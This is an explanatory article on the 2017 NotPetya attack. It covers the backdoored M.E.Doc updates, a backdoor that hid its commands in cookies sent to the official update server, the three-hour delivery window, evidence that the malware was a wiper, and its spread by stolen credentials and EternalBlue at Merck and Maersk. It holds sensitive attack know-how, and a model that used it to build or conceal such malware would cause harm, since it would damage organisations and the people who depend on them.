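# NotPetya's spread through a hijacked software update, and what it implies for widely used AI systems

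## What was NotPetya, and why was a tax program its way in?

NotPetya is malware (software written to do harm) that attackers released in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax and accounting program. It copied itself across the internal networks of the organisations that used the program and left their Windows computers unable to start. By the evening it had stopped work at Ukrainian banks, government agencies and power companies, and at multinationals such as the Danish shipping group Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018).

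NotPetya's name refers to Petya, a criminal program from early 2016 that locked computers and demanded payment for the key. The 2017 malware looked like Petya and reused some of its code, but researchers who took it apart found that it did something else. Security companies also called it Nyetya, ExPetr and Diskcoder.C.

### M.E.Doc and the firms that used it

Intellect Service, a small family-run software firm in Kyiv that later renamed itself Linkos Group, makes M.E.Doc. Companies use the program, which WIRED compares to TurboTax or Quicken, to keep their accounts and deal with Ukraine's tax systems. It was hard to avoid. According to a 2017 commentary on the news site TechCentral, M.E.Doc was one of only two programs that the tax service had authorised for filing electronic returns. Ukrainian business publications were also recommending it as a replacement for 1C, a Russian accounting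 package that some 300,000 local firms used, so some customers presumably switched to M.E.Doc to get away from Russian software.

Firms also found it awkward to do without the tax program. After the attack, the European Business Association, which represents companies in Ukraine, warned that firms needed so long to find, install and configure a substitute that they might fail to register their tax invoices for all of June. The tax code imposed fines for late registration even when the taxpayer was not at fault, so the government had to draft an amendment to spare these firms.

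Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network-equipment maker Cisco, reported that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the program. Talos investigated the servers of the program's maker, Intellect Service, with the company's consent, but does not explain where the percentage comes from. Reuters' *Ukraine finally battens down* gives about the same figure, possibly from the same source. *Ukraine software firm says computers compromised after cyber attack* (Stubbs and Williams, 2017) gives a probably more reliable figure of around 1 million computers, which came from Intellect Service's chief executive, Olesya Bilousova.

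Those users included the local offices of foreign companies, through which NotPetya reached companies far outside Ukraine. In Odessa, a finance executive in Maersk's Ukrainian operation had asked the IT staff to install M.E.Doc on a single computer. Maersk had nearly 80,000 employees and 574 offices in 130 countries, and WIRED describes that computer as the only foothold NotPetya needed. The antivirus company ESET found that affected companies outside Ukraine had VPN connections (encrypted links that join distant offices into one network) to their Ukrainian branches or to business partners there. A company could therefore be infected through a shared network even if its headquarters had never heard of M.E.Doc.

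Intellect Service's servers regularly sent out bug fixes, security patches and new features, and the copies of M.E.Doc in customers' offices fetched and installed them. The servers, the software that fetches the updates and the standing permission to change the product together make up an update channel. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) accounts for fourteen updates between 14 April and 22 June 2017, or roughly one every five days. That was too often for an accounts department to inspect them, so customers relied on the supplier.

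The attackers exploited this reliance by getting into Intellect Service's systems and hiding a backdoor in three of the fourteen updates. A backdoor is concealed code that lets an outsider give commands to a computer, and on 27 June the attackers used theirs to make customers' machines run NotPetya. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through a supplier they trust. Unlike the more familiar malicious email, it does not depend on the victim making a mistake, such as opening an attachment. Companies that keep their software up to date receive the backdoor sooner than those that do not.

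### The war and the group called Sandworm

Russia and Ukraine had been fighting an undeclared war since 2014, and attacks on Ukrainian computers had become part of it. In December 2015 Ukraine had the world's first blackout caused by malware, and it had a second in December 2016. Researchers attribute these attacks, and others on Ukrainian banks, railways, media companies and government bodies, to one group, which many call Sandworm. ESET's *The rise of TeleBots* (2016) introduced another name for the group, TeleBots, after a backdoor it relied on.

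ESET bases the link between these campaigns on shared code and methods, and declines to name a government. However, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) identified the group as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and gave both Sandworm and Telebots as names for it. An indictment does not establish guilt, and Russia had denied responsibility in the days after the attack.

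Before NotPetya, the group had already used a supplier to reach other targets and tried to disguise destruction as extortion. ESET reports that between January and March 2017, the group broke into another Ukrainian software company and used its VPN links to enter the networks of several financial institutions. In the group's first attacks of December 2016, its malware overwrote files and displayed a picture from the television series *Mr. Robot*, with no way to contact anyone. In the next wave, the attackers added contact details and demanded 222 bitcoins, about $250,000 at the time, an oddly high sum if they hoped to be paid.

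### Why paying could not bring the data back

NotPetya's victims saw a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Real ransomware encrypts a victim's data, scrambling it so that only someone with the key can read it, and the criminals then sell the key. A wiper is malware meant to destroy data, even if it is disguised as ransomware. The day after the attack, the security researcher Matt Suiche explained in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* (2017) that the practical difference is whether the program keeps a way to undo its changes.

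NotPetya encrypted individual documents, databases and archives. If it had sufficient privileges on the machine, it also replaced the master boot record, the small part of a disk that tells a computer where to find its operating system. After a forced restart, it encrypted the disk while displaying a fake disk-repair message.

The strongest evidence concerns the disk. The ransom screen displayed an "installation ID" for the victim to send to the attackers. In the original Petya, this string contained the information needed to recover the key, in a form that only the criminals could read. *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware*, from the antivirus company Kaspersky, traced how NotPetya produced the string and found that it came from a random number generator. The string had no connection to the key, so the attackers could not have used it to recover the key.

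A reader commenting under that analysis objected that the attackers might have kept a table matching each random ID to its key. The objection is fair, but ESET found that the key the malware generated contained characters that the ransom screen did not accept. Even if the attackers had used such a table to send a victim the right key, the victim could not have typed it in.

Suiche also cited a difference in how the two versions overwrote the disk. The 2016 Petya saved a recoverable copy of each section before replacing it, while the 2017 version overwrote eighteen sections without saving them. Suiche acknowledged that those sections hold nothing important on most machines, so the difference is weaker evidence than it seems.

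It is less clear whether the individual files could be recovered. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) says the malware stored the key for the files in a note called README.TXT, with the key encrypted so that only the attackers could unlock it. The attackers could therefore have unlocked files in principle, and WIRED slightly overstates the case in writing that no key existed. But ESET found errors in the file encryption that made recovery less likely, and a victim whose disk no longer started could not easily read the note.

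Victims also couldn't reach the attackers, because the email address for payments soon stopped working. The Kyiv Post counted 45 transactions to the attackers' bitcoin wallet, which comes to $13,500 if every payer sent the full amount. A caller told the Ukrainian security firm ISSP of another victim who had tried to pay, to no effect.

Paying was therefore useless for a locked disk, but that alone does not prove intent. Incompetent criminals could also have written ransomware that failed to work, and ESET describes the flaws in the file encryption as mistakes. Incompetence is hard to believe, though, because the attackers had secret access to most businesses in Ukraine and, as Talos points out, gave it up by using it so visibly. They are unlikely to have done that for a series of $300 payments. Talos concluded "with high confidence" that the purpose was destruction. Suiche guessed that the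 disguise was meant to steer press coverage towards anonymous criminals and away from a state, only weeks after WannaCry, a worldwide outbreak of ransomware, had primed people to expect that story.

### How far it reached

The attack came the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, when many people had already left for the holiday. WIRED lists at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies, two airports, more than 22 banks and nearly every federal agency among the victims. Card payments failed in shops and at petrol stations, and scientists at the Chernobyl cleanup site lost the use of their computers.

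Counts of the Ukrainian victims differ widely. Talos cites Ukraine's cyber police for a figure of more than 2,000 affected companies, while ISSP, a private security firm, counted at least 300. Both figures are minimums, so they do not strictly conflict, and ISSP may well have counted only the cases it knew of. The police figure is the better guide to scale. A senior official also estimated that the attack wiped 10% of all computers in Ukraine, but that estimate has no stated method.

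Microsoft saw infections in Ukraine and "another 64 countries", so accounts that count Ukraine give 65 and others give 64. About three quarters of the reported infections were in Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a US government-funded study of the attack on Maersk, gives 75%. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* gives more than 70%, and CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law, gives 80%.

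These shares are rough because nobody counted every machine. Microsoft's data showed fewer than 20,000 infected computers worldwide, yet Maersk alone had to replace 49,000, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Microsoft evidently saw only part of the outbreak, and the foreign share may be larger than the percentages suggest.

Besides Maersk and Merck, the best-known foreign victims were FedEx's delivery subsidiary TNT Express, the French building-materials group Saint-Gobain, the food producer Mondelēz and the consumer-goods maker Reckitt Benckiser. NotPetya also hit a hospital system in Pennsylvania, a chocolate factory in Tasmania and Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

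Sources disagree about whether the attackers meant to hit companies outside Ukraine. ESET says those victims were "most probably" unintended and thinks the attackers underestimated how well their malware would spread. Talos describes the targets as Ukraine and the organisations that chose to do business there, which would make the damage to Maersk less accidental. The choice of M.E.Doc fits both readings, since it was bound to reach both Ukrainian firms and foreign branches, but the damage at Rosneft fits ESET's reading better.

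### Delivery and spread

NotPetya attacked in two stages, delivery and spread. It first travelled through the update channel, from Intellect Service's servers to computers that ran M.E.Doc. It then spread inside each organisation as a worm, malware that copies itself from computer to computer without human action. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) describes the same sequence, with the update service followed by a set of tools for moving across networks. Those tools exploited flaws in Windows that Microsoft had fixed in March. Where that failed, the malware used credentials (passwords or equivalent tokens) stolen from machines already infected.

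Evidence from Talos and ESET indicates that the 22 June update delivered the backdoor. NotPetya itself came through that backdoor five days later. Some accounts confuse the two, including Idaho National Laboratory's, which says NotPetya lay dormant at Maersk from 22 June.

Talos saw infections at organisations with no obvious connection to Ukraine, yet concluded that every installation went back to the M.E.Doc update system. Bilousova also told reporters that there were traces on computers that had never run her company's product. This puzzled investigators at first, but the distinction between delivery and spread explains it. Once NotPetya had arrived through M.E.Doc, it needed only a network connection to reach computers that didn't have the program.

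Different parties also controlled the two stages. Intellect Service ran the update channel, and its customers could do little about what it delivered. Intellect Service had no control over how easily malware could then spread across the internal networks, which the customers ran themselves. If the attackers had delivered a wiper that could not spread, Maersk would have lost one computer in Odessa.

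## How did the attackers turn M.E.Doc's updates into a delivery route?

Most public knowledge of the delivery stage comes from two investigations in early July 2017. ESET examined every M.E.Doc update from that year but did not forensically examine Intellect Service's servers. Cisco Talos had logs from the servers and help from the engineers who ran them, and it confirmed what ESET had found in the software. In *M.E.Doc backdoor lets cybercriminals access computers* (2017), Doctor Web, another antivirus company, reports finding the same backdoor in a file from an infected customer's computer.

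### Hidden code in the version check

M.E.Doc regularly checked Intellect Service's update server for a newer version. The attackers added a backdoor to the routine that ran this check, inside a module of about 5 megabytes that also held a lot of legitimate code. The backdoor therefore started with each check and needed no separate program that an administrator might have noticed.

The backdoor first collected information that identified the computer's owner. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an EDRPOU number, a unique identifier similar to a tax number, which M.E.Doc stores with its accounting data. One copy of the program can handle the books of several firms, so the backdoor gathered every number it could find. It also took the user names and passwords for the firm's email and for its proxy, the server through which many offices reach the internet.

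Every two minutes, the backdoor sent a request to M.E.Doc's update server. It put the identifiers in a cookie, a short piece of text sent with a web request, and looked for instructions in the reply. ESET counted six kinds of instruction, which let the attackers run commands, copy files from the computer and install their own programs. One of the six saved a file, ran it and then tried to erase it. NotPetya started this way on the first machines it infected.

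With the identifiers, the attackers could tell customers apart before deciding what to send them. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), the indictment of the six GRU officers, alleges that they looked up some of the identifiers on a website, hosted on the same update server, that returned the company's name. ESET suspects that the attackers had already used M.E.Doc selectively to put other malware on the networks of high-value targets, and names one other backdoor delivered this way. Neither ESET nor Talos reports that the attackers used the identifiers to spare anyone on 27 June.

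Malware normally has to contact a server that the attackers control, and administrators watch for unfamiliar addresses. This backdoor contacted only M.E.Doc's official server, and its requests differed from genuine ones only in their cookies. The website-security company Wordfence explained that administrators saw M.E.Doc communicating with its own update server and assumed that nothing was wrong. A very attentive administrator might have wondered about the cookies, but had little reason to look at them. Blocking the traffic would also have cut a firm off from M.E.Doc's updates.

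### The rehearsal in May

The three backdoored updates came out on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Intellect Service released eleven clean ones between them, four from 24 April to 10 May and seven from 17 May to 21 June. Timestamps in the backdoored files suggest that someone compiled them (turned the source code into a working program) on the day of release or the day before. This probably explains why the US Department of Justice dates the third update to 21 June and ESET dates it to 22 June. Doctor Web's *BackDoor.Medoc.1* (2017) reports that the module was compiled at 17:58 on 21 June, so the attackers seem to have finished it that evening, and customers received it the next day.

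The attackers' first attempt at an outbreak, ransomware called XData, infected few machines, possibly because of a clean M.E.Doc update. ESET noticed XData on 18 May, mostly in Ukraine, where it appeared on computers right after M.E.Doc had run. Like NotPetya a month later, it took passwords from an infected computer's memory and used them to reach other computers on the same network.

ESET later offered a hypothesis to explain this. The attackers had placed their backdoor in the update of 15 May and did not expect the clean update of 17 May. When they sent XData through the backdoor on 18 May, most customers had already installed the clean version, which removed the backdoor.

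If that is right, the update of 17 May accidentally removed the backdoor from customers' computers, and those who updated fastest were safest. Updating quickly gave no protection in June, because ESET lists no clean update between 22 June and the attack. The hypothesis fits the dates well, but it remains a plausible guess because ESET has no figures for how many customers had installed the May update. ESET had earlier suggested that XData might have been a test before a more effective strike. Whether or not the attackers intended it as a test, it served as a rehearsal for NotPetya, since they used the same supplier and backdoor and much the same way of spreading.

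The XData outbreak was also a warning, but few people understood it. Someone posted the keys that unlocked victims' files, ESET published a decryption tool, and the press took little notice. Because there were few infections, ESET wrongly assumed at the time that the attackers had sent malicious messages through M.E.Doc's built-in messaging system and that victims had opened them. According to BleepingComputer's *Ukrainian Police Seize Servers From Where NotPetya Outbreak First Spread*, users complained on M.E.Doc's own forum in May about infections, and the Ukrainian press reported that someone had compromised M.E.Doc's servers.

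### Three hours on 27 June

The backdoor sent its requests to Intellect Service's server, so the attackers needed a way to answer from there. They had one by 22 June. Talos found signs in that day's logs that the update server was passing requests on to an outside machine. Talos had no logs for April or May, but thought it reasonable to assume that the same had happened then.

On 27 June the attackers redirected the traffic again. One of them logged in with an Intellect Service administrator's stolen credentials and tried to take over the root account, which has unlimited control of a machine. The first attempt failed, but a second succeeded five seconds later. The intruder then changed the settings of the web server, the program that answers requests from the internet, so that it forwarded update traffic to a rented machine and passed the replies back. According to the indictment, that machine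 was in France. To customers, the connection still appeared to end at M.E.Doc.

The times below come from Talos. Kyiv was three hours ahead of UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Time in Kyiv | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:59:14 | 11:59 | The intruder gains root access |
| 09:11:59 | 12:11 | The redirection of update traffic begins |
| 12:31:12 | 15:31 | The server logs the last redirected request |
| 12:33 | 15:33 | The intruder restores the original settings |
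| 14:11:07 | 17:11 | A connection from an unknown Latvian address ends |
| 19:46 | 22:46 | The attackers wipe their rented machine |

Talos could reconstruct the window because thousands of redirected requests to the attackers' machine timed out and Intellect Service's server logged the failures. Successful requests would not appear among these errors, so the first and last failures mark the window's start and end only approximately. However, Talos also saw no newly infected organisations outside those times in data from customers' computers. The US Department of Justice gives the window as 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time (09:14 to 12:31 UTC).

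The window therefore lasted about 3 hours and 19 minutes. A computer that ran M.E.Doc throughout would have checked for instructions about a hundred times. One that was switched off during those hours could not receive NotPetya through M.E.Doc, but another machine on its network could still infect it later.

The attackers ended the delivery themselves by putting the old settings back on M.E.Doc's server, which then returned to giving ordinary replies. Talos found no sign that Intellect Service or the police had cut them off. *Nyetya Malware & MeDoc Connection*, by the Talos researchers Rascagneres and Maynor, lists among the investigators' early questions why they could not see the malware start when they ran M.E.Doc again. It did not start because the backdoor no longer had anything to fetch.

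None of the investigators explains why the attackers stopped when they did. The attackers may have wanted to hide the route, as the wiping of the rented machine suggests. By then, NotPetya was also spreading without further deliveries.

A log that Doctor Web obtained from a customer's computer shows M.E.Doc launching different ransomware at 15:41 on 27 June. This was probably the WannaCry imitation that, according to SecurityWeek, reached victims by the same route but drew less attention than NotPetya. If the computer's clock showed Kyiv time, the launch came eight minutes after the intruder had restored the settings, which does not fit the timeline neatly. The clock may have been wrong, or the attackers may have kept some other way of answering M.E.Doc's requests for a little longer.

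### What was waiting from 22 June

Before 27 June, the attackers had put only the backdoor on customers' computers. Idaho National Laboratory claims that NotPetya lay dormant there, but its own report cites Microsoft data showing that a command made M.E.Doc load NotPetya's file at about 10:30 UTC on 27 June. That time falls inside the window that Talos found. The US Department of Justice also alleges that the attackers did not push the NotPetya file to customers until 27 June.

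Readers could easily mistake the update for NotPetya itself, because on 30 June, before it had described the backdoor, ESET wrote of a malicious update that computers had applied automatically. Even the indictment is imprecise. One paragraph describes the June update file as delivering the malware, although the previous paragraph distinguishes the update from the malware.

The difference matters for judging what victims could have noticed. Idaho National Laboratory lists 102 possible signs of the attack before the final damage, and considers 22 of them more likely to have attracted attention in the preceding five days. But some of these signs came from NotPetya spreading between computers, which did not begin until 27 June. An antivirus scan of the M.E.Doc computer on 26 June could not have found NotPetya, which was not there yet. At best it could have found the backdoor, which ESET and Doctor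 Web did not describe until July.

Because the attackers held NotPetya back until the morning of the attack, they could also have sent a different program, chosen only some of their victims, or called off the attack at any point before then.

### Servers, source code and signatures

It remains unclear how the attackers first got into Intellect Service. Talos and ESET both found a web shell on its server, a hidden page that lets anyone with the password control the machine. The file is dated 31 May, almost seven weeks after the first backdoored update, so unless the attackers falsified the date, they already had another way in when they added it.

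The Ukrainian police thought that the attackers had taken over a developer's computer, which could have put a backdoor into M.E.Doc as early as 15 May, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian police seize computers that spread NotPetya*. That date is a month too late, because ESET found the backdoor in the April update. *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says that the attackers had compromised M.E.Doc's development environment, the systems on which programmers write and build the product, as far back as 14 April.

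ESET considered it very unlikely that anyone could have added the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code, the readable text from which programmers build the finished program. It inferred this from how well the attackers fitted their code into the product, but the inference is not conclusive. The module uses .NET, a Microsoft programming framework whose finished programs are fairly easy to turn back into readable code. ESET used a tool that does this to read the backdoor, and the attackers could have studied the original module the same way. The indictment does allege that they gained access to the "software code" but does not describe how.

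If the attackers had changed the master copy of the source code and nobody had noticed, every later release would presumably have contained the backdoor, but eleven did not. It seems more likely that the attackers altered individual releases shortly before customers received them, which would also fit the compilation times.

Intellect Service had done little to keep intruders out. BleepingComputer reports that its update server ran outdated versions of three programs. One of them, which handled file transfers, had publicly known flaws, and step-by-step instructions for exploiting them were a Google search away. The Kyiv Post, relaying BleepingComputer, adds that the company had not updated its servers since 2013. The Verge's *Ukranian company that spread Petya could face criminal charges for vulnerability* reports that an independent analyst, Jonathan Nichols, found an alarming vulnerability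 in the update servers. Rascagneres and Maynor judged that exploiting the company's web and update servers "would be trivial" in several ways.

These findings show that breaking in would have been easy, but not that the attackers used those routes. On 27 June they had an administrator's credentials, so they did not need to exploit old software. How they stole those credentials is also unknown.

Accounts conflict over whether Intellect Service signed its code. A cryptographic signature shows that software came from the holder of a given key and hasn't been altered since. BleepingComputer says the update mechanism used neither signed programs nor HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and lets a program check that it has reached the right server. Venafi likewise says that M.E.Doc had no code signing and that its web servers had no certificates to prove their identity. Venafi sells products for managing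 keys and certificates, so it had a commercial interest in that diagnosis. CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in a software foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, says instead that the attackers seem to have compromised the keys for signing updates.

These versions are hard to reconcile, since attackers cannot steal signing keys that a company does not have. CNCF offers no evidence for its version, and the other is more likely. The HTTPS claim has some independent support, because the Ukrainian police's first description of the update feature, reproduced in English by CERT-EU, gives an unencrypted web address. The signing claim has less support, as neither ESET nor Talos discusses it. Whether signatures would have helped depends partly on where the attackers inserted their code, since a supplier can unknowingly sign a backdoor along with the rest of an update.

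### Public denial and private cooperation

Intellect Service publicly denied any compromise for about a week while privately cooperating with investigators. Rascagneres and Maynor say that Talos was in contact with the company less than five hours after the first alert and found its representatives very cooperative. Two specialists arrived in Ukraine on the evening of 29 June. The company's engineers and administrators took them through the system and gave them log files and code, and by 1 July Talos had found traces of the intruder in the logs.

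Two days later the owners, managing partner Olesya Linnik and her father Sergei, the general director, were still telling Reuters that their product was clean (Firstpost, *Family firm denies any involvement in NotPetya cyber attack*, 2017). Olesya said they had checked the update package "100 times" and that the server logs showed no trace of the virus. She also compared M.E.Doc to an email program, which nobody would blame for a virus someone sent through it. The comparison fails because the attackers had altered M.E.Doc itself.

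The Linniks may nevertheless have believed what they said. Talos does not report when it told them its findings, and anyone who searched the June update for NotPetya would not have found it, because the update contained only the backdoor. SecurityWeek also took the clean updates between the backdoored ones as a sign that the company did not know about the compromise.

Serhiy Demydiuk, the head of Ukraine's cyber police, said antivirus firms had told the company many times that its systems were insecure, UNIAN reported. He said those responsible would face criminal liability for this neglect. The condition of the servers makes the charge of neglect believable. Demydiuk also claimed that the company's leaders had known of a virus in their software and done nothing. He gave no evidence for this, and told Reuters he would bring charges if investigators confirmed it.

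On 4 July the police seized the company's servers (Fortune, 2017). According to the Associated Press' *Ukrainian police seize software company's servers*, they had detected "new activity" there, and a spokeswoman suggested that M.E.Doc had sent or was preparing another update. The police statements did not describe any new malware, so it is hard to judge how serious this was. The police still had good reason to take the servers, because any customer running the June version had a backdoor that checked M.E.Doc's server for instructions.

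By the next day the company had reversed its position. Its chief executive, Olesya Bilousova, told reporters that every computer on the same local network as M.E.Doc was now a threat (Sheridan, 2017, *Updates to NotPetya Lead to Server Seizure at Ukrainian Software Firm*). She said that the machines the attack had not yet affected needed the most attention.

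## How did it disable whole companies within minutes, and why was it not stopped?

By the time Bilousova warned customers about their local networks, NotPetya had already spread across them. Security specialists call this spread between computers in the same organisation lateral movement. Most office networks make it easy because IT staff have to manage thousands of machines remotely. An administrator's account has permission to copy a program to another computer and start it there. NotPetya mostly spread in the same way, using stolen logins.

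### From one computer to the next

To spread, NotPetya first had to find other computers. Gofman (2017), a security researcher at Microsoft, found that it got a list from Windows of workstations and domain controllers, the servers that control who can log in to which machines. Domain controllers often assign network addresses too, so if NotPetya could reach one, it read the address ranges in use and searched those as well. An infected domain controller was far more dangerous than an infected laptop. Microsoft (2017) reported that infected workstations searched only their own part of the network, while infected servers, especially domain controllers, searched many parts.

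NotPetya then needed credentials. When people logged in to a computer, Windows kept their credentials in its memory so they didn't have to retype a password for every shared folder. In 2011 the French researcher Benjamin Delpy released a program called Mimikatz to show that an intruder could read those credentials. NotPetya included a tool that shared code with Mimikatz and worked if the malware had enough control of the machine. According to Microsoft, NotPetya also collected some saved logins and could act through the session of whoever was logged in.

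Once NotPetya had a working login, it copied itself to the next machine over ordinary file sharing. It started the copy with PsExec or WMIC, two Microsoft tools that administrators use to run programs on remote computers. This worked without any malfunction, because the login was valid and its owner was allowed to give the command.

How far NotPetya spread this way depended on whose credentials were in memory. In Gofman's laboratory tests, it used the current user's account and only one other, apparently that of the last user in memory. An ordinary employee's login might give it access to very few other machines, while an administrator's might give it access to nearly all of them.

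Gofman found that if the stolen logins failed, NotPetya used two exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. The US National Security Agency had developed one of them, EternalBlue, and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked it along with the other, EternalRomance. Both attack an old version of the system that Windows uses to share files and printers. EternalBlue works because Windows miscalculated the memory needed for certain incoming messages and set aside too little. An attacker could send a message that overflowed this space and made the computer run part of the message as a program. The attacker needs no password, and nobody at the target has to click on anything.

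Microsoft released a patch (a software fix) for both flaws on 14 March 2017, fifteen weeks before the attack. NotPetya skipped the exploits if it found certain programs, which Idaho National Laboratory identifies as antivirus products, running.

### Why patched machines still fell

The patch fixed the flaw in file sharing but did not protect against stolen passwords. Suppose a company has patched 999 of its 1,000 computers. NotPetya takes over the unpatched one with EternalBlue, searches that computer's memory and finds the password of an administrator who had logged in to repair it. The other 999 computers accept the password because it is genuine. Delpy described the same combination to WIRED, with passwords taken from unpatched computers used to get into patched ones.

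NotPetya could get into a company that used M.E.Doc even if all its computers were patched, because the update channel had already put it on one machine. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, explained his company's losses this way in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*. He said Maersk had patched its machines "appropriately" against EternalBlue. But Maersk was about to move its M.E.Doc server to the cloud, and on 26 June a domain administrator, whose account worked across the whole network, logged in to take an inventory of it. The first credentials NotPetya stole the next day were that administrator's.

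Banks guessed that Maersk would have lost 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000 if its staff had held administrator rights only for short, approved periods. He did not explain why, but his guess fits Gofman's finding that how far NotPetya spread depended on the last account in memory.

WIRED's sources inside Maersk gave a worse account of the patching. Some servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and a group of IT executives had complained in 2016 that patching was imperfect. Banks may have meant only the machines that Microsoft still supported. His explanation doesn't depend on how well Maersk patched, since a domain administrator's login would have given access to both patched and unpatched machines.

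At Oschadbank, Ukraine's second-largest bank, ISSP found about 90% of the computers locked. The surviving logs showed that NotPetya had obtained an administrator's credentials there, as it had at Maersk.

*EternalGlue part one* (Whitehouse, 2017) describes how a client asked the security firm NCC Group to rebuild NotPetya without the destructive part, to measure what the real one would have done to the client's network. Infosecurity Magazine reported that two researchers spent four months on the harmless copy and ran it in the client's live network. At first it did not spread, partly because the client's antivirus software kept blocking it. On the third run it found an unpatched machine. When it did spread, the client said, it "moved fast and aggressively in 30 minutes" because of a mistake in Active Directory, the Windows system that records accounts and their rights.

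The NCC researchers concluded that the worm would not spread through ordinary users' accounts but was certain to spread through an account with unlimited rights. They also said that it would not spread at all in a fully patched network, which seems to contradict Banks. The difference probably depends on which machine is infected first. If that machine has no administrator's credentials in memory, NotPetya has to get them from an unpatched machine, and a fully patched network has none. At Maersk, the first machine already held the credentials.

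### Ninety seconds at Merck

The most detailed timing for a single company comes from Merck's dispute with its insurers. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) states that NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds of the first infection, about 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually over 40,000.

If the outbreak started with a single machine and grew at a steady exponential rate, the number of infected machines doubled about every 7 seconds. Going from 1 machine to 10,000 takes about 13.3 doublings (2^13.3 ≈ 10,000), and 90 seconds divided by 13.3 is 6.8 seconds.

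The next doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000, took 210 seconds, or about thirty times as long. At the earlier pace, NotPetya would have reached all 40,000 machines in under two minutes. A worm's growth slows like this when it has already infected most of the machines it can easily reach. The remaining machines at Merck may have been switched off, isolated from the others or set up so that they did not accept the stolen credentials. The court does not say which, or how long the last 20,000 took.

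It is reasonable to assume a single starting machine, because Merck's own investigation and the insurers' consultants both traced the infection to one server in Merck's Ukrainian office. Even ten starting machines would lengthen the doubling time only to about 9 seconds. The calculation treats 20,000 as a running total, as the insurance trade publication PropertyCasualty360 did in its account of the ruling. If the court meant 20,000 further machines, the slowdown would be less sharp.

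Steady doubling is harder to defend because it would require each infected machine to infect one more every seven seconds, and NotPetya may not have worked like that. Gofman found that it attacked many targets at the same time, so one server with an administrator's password and a list of addresses could have infected a large number of machines by itself. The seven-second figure is an average that conveys the pace, and nobody measured it.

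A laboratory experiment gives another reason for caution. Nguyen, Alain and colleagues, in *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, released NotPetya ten times on a network of 50 unpatched Windows 7 machines. The malware tried the first machine's credentials on the others without success, so the experiment in effect measured the exploit alone. NotPetya spent more than 1,200 seconds scanning and waiting before it infected a second machine. It then infected the rest at about five seconds each, and reached all 50 after an average of 1,454 seconds, or about 24 minutes. The first machine infected all the others, so the number of infected machines did not grow by repeated doubling.

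The researchers tested one sample of NotPetya on small virtual machines, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain. Merck had lost 20,000 machines long before the laboratory network lost its second. Even without the long wait, one computer infecting another every five seconds would have reached only 18 in a minute and a half. In the first minutes at Merck, NotPetya almost certainly spread mostly by using stolen credentials.

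Other victims reported similar speeds. ISSP, which monitored its clients' networks in real time, told WIRED that NotPetya took 45 seconds to bring down the network of a large Ukrainian bank and 16 seconds to bring down part of a transit hub where ISSP had installed its equipment as a demonstration. Adam Banks of Maersk said that NotPetya infected 55,000 of the company's user machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, when it "basically ran out of things to infect".

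The counts for Maersk are approximate. The same Computer Weekly article says the company had 6,200 servers in total, fewer than the number supposedly infected. Idaho National Laboratory also gives seven minutes, but this is weak confirmation because it draws on public accounts and may well have taken the figure from Banks. The order of magnitude is believable because Merck's figures are similar and come from litigation between opposing parties.

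### The wait before the restart

NotPetya waited before locking a computer. It scheduled a restart and used the time until then to encrypt files and infect other machines. Microsoft found that it chose a random delay of 10 to 60 minutes. *NotPetya Campaign*, which the security company Secureworks published within about two days of the attack, puts the delay at one to two hours. Microsoft's figure is probably more accurate, because its analysis reproduces the command that scheduled the restart.

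The delay helped the worm because a computer that has restarted into a locked state can no longer infect anything. It also kept victims from noticing. Idaho National Laboratory considers the unplanned restart the first obvious sign of trouble, and the earliest restart came ten minutes after infection. Maersk's network, if Banks is right, was lost after seven. By the time the first employee had anything to report, there was hardly anything left to protect. (The 45 seconds at the Ukrainian bank must therefore refer to infection, since screens would not have gone dark until later.)

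After the restart, NotPetya displayed a false disk-repair screen that copied the look of a genuine Windows tool and warned users not to switch off. Idaho National Laboratory explains that the malware was encrypting the master file table, the index a computer uses to find its files, and that a user who pulled the plug might have interrupted it. Obeying the warning therefore gave the malware time to finish encrypting. The laboratory says elsewhere that the screen gave the malware time to spread, but that can't be right for the machine displaying it, because Windows was no longer running there.

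The random delay also made the first restarts look like an ordinary fault. Lewis Woodcock, Maersk's head of cybersecurity compliance, recalled that laptops were "sporadically restarting" that morning and that it did not look like a cyberattack (Palmer, 2019, *Ransomware*). An IT administrator in Copenhagen, whom WIRED calls Henrik Jensen, blamed the central IT department in England for restarting his computer without warning. Then he saw the other screens in the room go black one after another.

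### How long people needed

The times below start from different points, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | NotPetya has infected about 10,000 machines at Merck | New Jersey Appellate Division |
| 7 minutes | It has infected nearly all of Maersk's network | Computer Weekly |
| 10 to 60 minutes | An infected computer restarts | Microsoft |
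| More than 2 hours | Maersk's staff disconnect the global network | WIRED |
| About half a day | A researcher finds a way to protect single computers | Wordfence |
| 3 days | Maersk fully understands the malware | Idaho National Laboratory |
| 1 week | Police seize M.E.Doc's servers | WIRED |

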